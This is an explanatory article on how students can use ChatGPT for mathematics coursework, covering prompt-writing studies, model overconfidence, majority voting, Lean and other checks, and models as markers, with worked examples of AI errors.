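Supriadi and Suherman report a rank correlation of 0.784, where 1 would mean that the two ratings put the students in the same order. The counts in the table give about 0.85. Either figure is very high for a study of students, but a correlation alone doesn't show that better prompts lead to better mathematics.

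One student's conversation shows why that doesn't follow. Asked to find the area between sin x and cos x from x = 0 to x = π, the AI integrated sin x − cos x over the whole interval and got 2. The student replied that the curves cross at π/4, that cos x is higher before that point, and that the integral needed to be split in two. The AI then gave the correct area, 2√2.

That second prompt received the highest rating, but it contains nearly all the mathematics in the problem. Only someone who already understood areas between curves could have written it, and that person could also have finished the calculation alone. The prompt and reasoning ratings also overlap by design, because the top prompt level requires the student to challenge the AI's errors and the top reasoning score requires the student to refute them.

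Differences in ability alone can produce a pattern like this. In a hypothetical class, half the students are strong, and each strong student has a 90% chance of writing a good prompt and, independently, a 90% chance of reasoning well. For the other half, both chances are 10%. Although prompts have no effect on reasoning in this example, 82% of the students with good prompts reason well, compared with 18% of those with poor ones.

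Supriadi and Suherman warn against a causal reading and mention prior knowledge as a possible explanation. Researchers would have to assign prompts to students at random to separate the effect of the prompts from that of prior knowledge. The study also measured the students' reasoning, not the AI's accuracy, so it can't show which prompts make ChatGPT more accurate.

As published, the AI's corrected working still has sin x − cos x in both integrals, which gives 1 − √2 and 1 + √2, a total of 2. The first integrand should have been cos x − sin x, which gives √2 − 1 and the correct total of 2√2. This may be a copying mistake in the article, but a student who handed in that working would have the correct answer and an error in the steps leading to it.

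### An example prompt

The prompt below is for a first-year analysis exercise. It leaves out "think step by step" and "you are an expert" because neither is likely to help a current model.

> Let f be a real-valued function that is uniformly continuous on (0, 1). Must f be bounded? Give a proof or a counterexample.
>
> This is for a first-year analysis course. Use only the definition of uniform continuity and basic facts about inequalities. Do not extend f to [0, 1].
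>
> Justify every step, and tell me about any step you can't justify.
>
> Then explain where your argument would fail for f(x) = 1/x.

| Part of the prompt | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The problem in full | Without the word "uniformly", the answer changes from yes to no. | Strong. A model can't recover a missing condition. |
| "Must f be bounded?" | A neutral question doesn't push the model towards a proof. | Moderate. Models have "proved" many false statements, but neutral wording doesn't prevent every mistake. |
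| The course and its limits | A short proof extends f to [0, 1], which the course may not have covered. | Indirect, from marks that GPT-4o lost at UCL. |
| Justification of every step | Small gaps cost marks, and an admitted gap is easier to find. | Indirect, from experts' comments on GPT-5 Pro's proofs. |
| The test with 1/x | This function is continuous on (0, 1) but unbounded, so a proof that also works for it must be wrong. | Logically sound, but its effect on accuracy is unknown. |

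A good answer starts by choosing a distance δ such that f changes by less than 1 between any two points closer than δ. It then cuts (0, 1) into N equal pieces shorter than δ. Every value of f is within 1 of its value at the midpoint of some piece, and there are only N midpoints, so f is bounded. The first step fails for 1/x because between x and x/2 the function changes by 1/x, which is more than 1 on this interval however close the two points are.

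## How can a user find out that an answer is wrong?

ChatGPT's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the 2023 GHOSTS test, it almost never expressed doubt, even in answers that were entirely wrong. OpenAI's newest models admit failure much more often, at least on research problems, but users still need ways to check answers themselves.

### Stated confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors partly to the way developers score models. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing would score better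 than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Training that rewards only correct final answers creates the same incentive to guess.

A user can ask ChatGPT how likely its answer is to be right. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. In 2026, researchers found large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy in mathematics.

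The gap between ChatGPT's stated confidence and its accuracy is largest on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The researchers removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. On the other 87, the model's average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

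| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The percentages were far too high, but they contained some information. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

Letting the model choose the problems probably made it look more overconfident than it is. If its estimates are partly noise, the conjectures with high estimates will include many it overrated. Predicting success on an open conjecture is also harder than judging a finished answer to a homework problem.

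*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions closer to homework, 500 of them from the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange. The model stated its confidence before and after answering each question. When answers were grouped by stated confidence, that confidence differed from the group's actual accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points before answering and 32 afterwards. Confidence stated afterwards was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one about 75% of the time. Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which leaves little room for working and may have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy.

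Kale also had 200 wrong answers sorted by type. The answers came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and covered mathematics, logic and trivia. The models' confidence was highest for answers with invented facts or misused theorems, averaging 76% even after the model had answered, and lowest for answers with faulty reasoning. An unfamiliar theorem is therefore worth looking up even when the answer sounds confident.

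Stated confidence can't help a user compare answers if it hardly varies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 test of question answering outside mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern when three small reasoning models answered mathematics questions, with fewer than 5% of replies having a confidence below 50%. Even after training meant to correct this, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

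If a model's confidence barely changes with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and may be too low on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 11 models on tests of reading, science and logic.

None of these tests covers a GPT-6 model. GPT-6 Astra tends to label its wrong answers as guesses, which suggests that newer models may give better warnings. For now, a student could use ChatGPT's stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, but not to decide which ones to skip.

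### Asking the same question several times

A majority vote means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose each answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, independently of the others, and a marker records only whether it is right or wrong. The chance that at least three out of five are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

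In the formula, 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five answers are right, and 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. Taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. But if each answer has only a 0.4 chance of being right, a majority of the five is right just 32% of the time. In practice, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes, because the wrong answers may all be different.

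The calculation also requires the 0.7 to apply to each question separately. If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 0.5 chance on the other half, its average is still 70%, but taking the majority of five answers raises that only to about 75%. Voting doesn't correct errors that the model repeats every time.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, the share of correct votes among n answers varies as much as it would among

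n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand are worth only about ten.

Reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave two Qwen3 models five tests with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so turning it off would be a mistake. Althoubi then tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, but none reliably beat choosing the most common answer.

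Asking a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on more than 350 models, in which two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

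Voting doesn't apply directly to proofs, because every answer ends with the conclusion stated in the question. Several different arguments may also all be correct. On a prove-or-disprove question, a user can take a vote on "true" or "false", but still has to check the proof or counterexample.

### Checking the subgroup question

One of the UCL exam questions shows how to do that. The question was whether the 2 × 2 matrices with positive determinant and positive trace form a subgroup of the group of all invertible 2 × 2 real matrices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the trace is a + d. Walker and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes claimed to prove that the set is a subgroup. At other times, it correctly said that the set is not one but gave an invalid counterexample.

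A subgroup must contain the identity matrix, the inverse of each of its members and the product of any two of them.

1. The identity has determinant 1 and trace 2, so it is in the set.
2. The inverse of a matrix in the set has determinant 1/(ad − bc) and trace (a + d)/(ad − bc). Both are positive, so the inverse is in the set too.
3. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so it is positive. The trace has no such rule.
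4. Rotation by 60° has rows (1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, 1/2). Its determinant is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1 and its trace is 1, so it is in the set.
5. The square of this matrix is rotation by 120°, with rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −1/2). Its trace is −1, so it is not in the set.

The set is therefore not closed under multiplication, so it is not a subgroup. It meets every other requirement, which may be why a false proof can look convincing.

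To check a counterexample, the user has to confirm that both matrices are in the set and that their product isn't. If an answer multiplies the identity by the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the product has trace −2 and isn't in the set. But the second matrix also has trace −2, so it isn't in the set either. The counterexample is therefore invalid, although the answer is right that the set isn't closed under multiplication.

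A user can test a false proof by trying its claim on actual matrices, but the choice of matrices matters. If all the entries are positive, the product's entries and trace are positive too, so a student who tried only such matrices would never find the problem. If the entries are drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, between a quarter and a third of the pairs in the set have a product outside it, so ten random pairs from the set would include a counterexample at least 94% of the time.

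### What different checks cost and can settle

| Check | Typical cost | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A minute or two | Whether a value solves an equation | Other solutions, and gaps in the argument |
| Numerical tests | Minutes, or seconds with code | That a general claim is false | Rare exceptions; it can't prove the claim |
| Computer algebra | Minutes, once the user knows the software | Derivatives, determinants and many integrals | A wrong set-up or an unstated condition |
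| A second model | Minutes, and perhaps a subscription | Nothing by itself, but it may point to an error | Errors that both models make |
| Lean | Often hours for a beginner | Every step of a formal proof | A formal statement that doesn't match the exercise |
| A human expert | Minutes to hours of someone else's time | The argument, the wording and what the course allows | An occasional oversight |

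Quick checks catch many errors in calculations. If ChatGPT gives 3 and −2 as the solutions of √(x + 6) = x, substitution rules out −2, because √4 is 2. But if it gives only 1 as the solution of x² = x, substitution confirms that 1 works without revealing that 0 is also a solution. Computer algebra can miss cases too. A program may give xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) as the antiderivative of xⁿ without excluding n = −1, where the formula fails.

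ChatGPT can run numerical tests and algebra software itself, which makes these checks easier. But if its answer is based on a misinterpretation of the problem, its code may be too. The user can check for this by comparing the equation or condition in the code with the original question.

Lean gives the strongest guarantee that the steps of a proof are valid, but the user still has to check that the proof is of the right statement. For example, Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" can be proved in it. Khaitan and colleagues formalised the solutions to 13 of their problems in about 13,000 lines. The library lacked some of the geometry they needed, so several proofs assume geometric facts. Such gaps are less of an obstacle for coursework, because the library covers much of undergraduate mathematics.

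The researchers also had one model translate the Lean statements back into English and another compare the translations with the original problems. In an early draft, this check exposed a missing condition. Without it, one theorem's hypothesis would have been impossible to satisfy, so the theorem would have applied to no cases.

A problem can also be faulty before anyone puts it into Lean. In two of the 100 conjectures, the English version left out a condition, and the model solved the easier problem that remained. One version allowed a = 0, so an equation imposed no real restriction. The proofs were valid but didn't answer the questions the mathematicians had meant to ask.

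### Using a model as a marker

A user can also ask ChatGPT or another model to mark a solution. Several of the model graders in *QEDBENCH* were too generous, but other tests show that results depend heavily on what the grader is given.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations mark 28 students' scripts from an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. A strict prompt told the models to require explicit evidence and complete justification, while a lenient one told them to give credit for valid ideas even if the notation or presentation was imperfect. The table compares the models' total marks with the human marks. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks have a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means they have none.

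| Marker | Average error, strict | Average error, lenient | Correlation, strict | Correlation, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 points | 11.3 points | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.7 points | 11.8 points | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 points | 11.1 points | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.7 points | 8.0 points | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 8.2 points | 0.01 | 0.20 |

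The lenient prompt brought every model's marks closer to the human marks and cut ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's average error by almost five points. But it didn't make the models much better at distinguishing strong scripts from weak ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro became worse at it.

These errors are large. Judging from the published figures, the students' human marks spanned only about 30 points. Giving every student the class average would probably have produced an error about as small as the best model's, or smaller. The narrow range also explains how Gemini 3.5 Flash could have one of the lowest errors even though its marks barely separated strong students from weak ones. The study uses only one human mark per script, so it can't show how much two human markers would have disagreed.

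*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares models' marking of proofs with that of experts. The researchers put deliberate errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts marked the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count most. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. When the models had a correct solution and a marking scheme to consult, their agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. A student who asks ChatGPT to check a homework proof usually has neither to give it.

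Rewording the grading prompt made a modest difference. Across three prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.52 to 0.64, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.32 to 0.36. Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.1 to 2.9 points too many, out of 7, with all three prompts. Taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement by only about 5% over a single mark, though the low sampling temperature already made repeated marks similar.

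A marking scheme made much more difference to OpenAI's models. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 mark competition proofs out of 7. With only the problem and the proof, it gave about one point too many on average and came within a point of the experts' mark 46.5% of the time. With a marking scheme, it was slightly too harsh and came within a point 74.9% of the time. When more than one human expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

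A student who has a marking scheme or the lecturer's solution to a similar problem should therefore give it to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's objections are also more useful than a mark such as 6 out of 7, because the student can check them. For example, the student can check a claim that step 4 divides by a number that could be zero.

### Can students spot the errors?

There is little direct evidence on this question. In Supriadi and Suherman's study, 20 of the 85 students accepted a wrong answer from an AI system. This suggests that many students can notice at least some mistakes, but it is weak evidence about long proofs. The Warwick survey found that general distrust is common, but distrust doesn't help a student find the faulty line. Even experts can be misled at first, as Feldman and Karbasi were by two of GPT-5's proofs.

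In a University of Cambridge experiment, Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides asked GPT-4 to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. GPT-4 used algebra. When they pressed it for a geometrical solution, its answer was that none was available, because the rectangle's diagonal can't be used to double its size. The error is easy to miss because the claim about the diagonal is true, but other geometrical solutions exist.

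The statement about the diagonal is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Doubling the area while keeping the proportions means multiplying each side by √2. If the sides are a and b, the diagonals of the squares drawn on them have lengths a√2 and b√2, and a rectangle with those sides has area 2ab.

Stylianides warns that students can't assume ChatGPT's proofs are valid, as they could with those in a reputable textbook, and wants mathematics courses to teach them how to evaluate such proofs. In this case, a student who checked only the claim about the diagonal would have missed the mistake, which was in the inference marked by the word "because".
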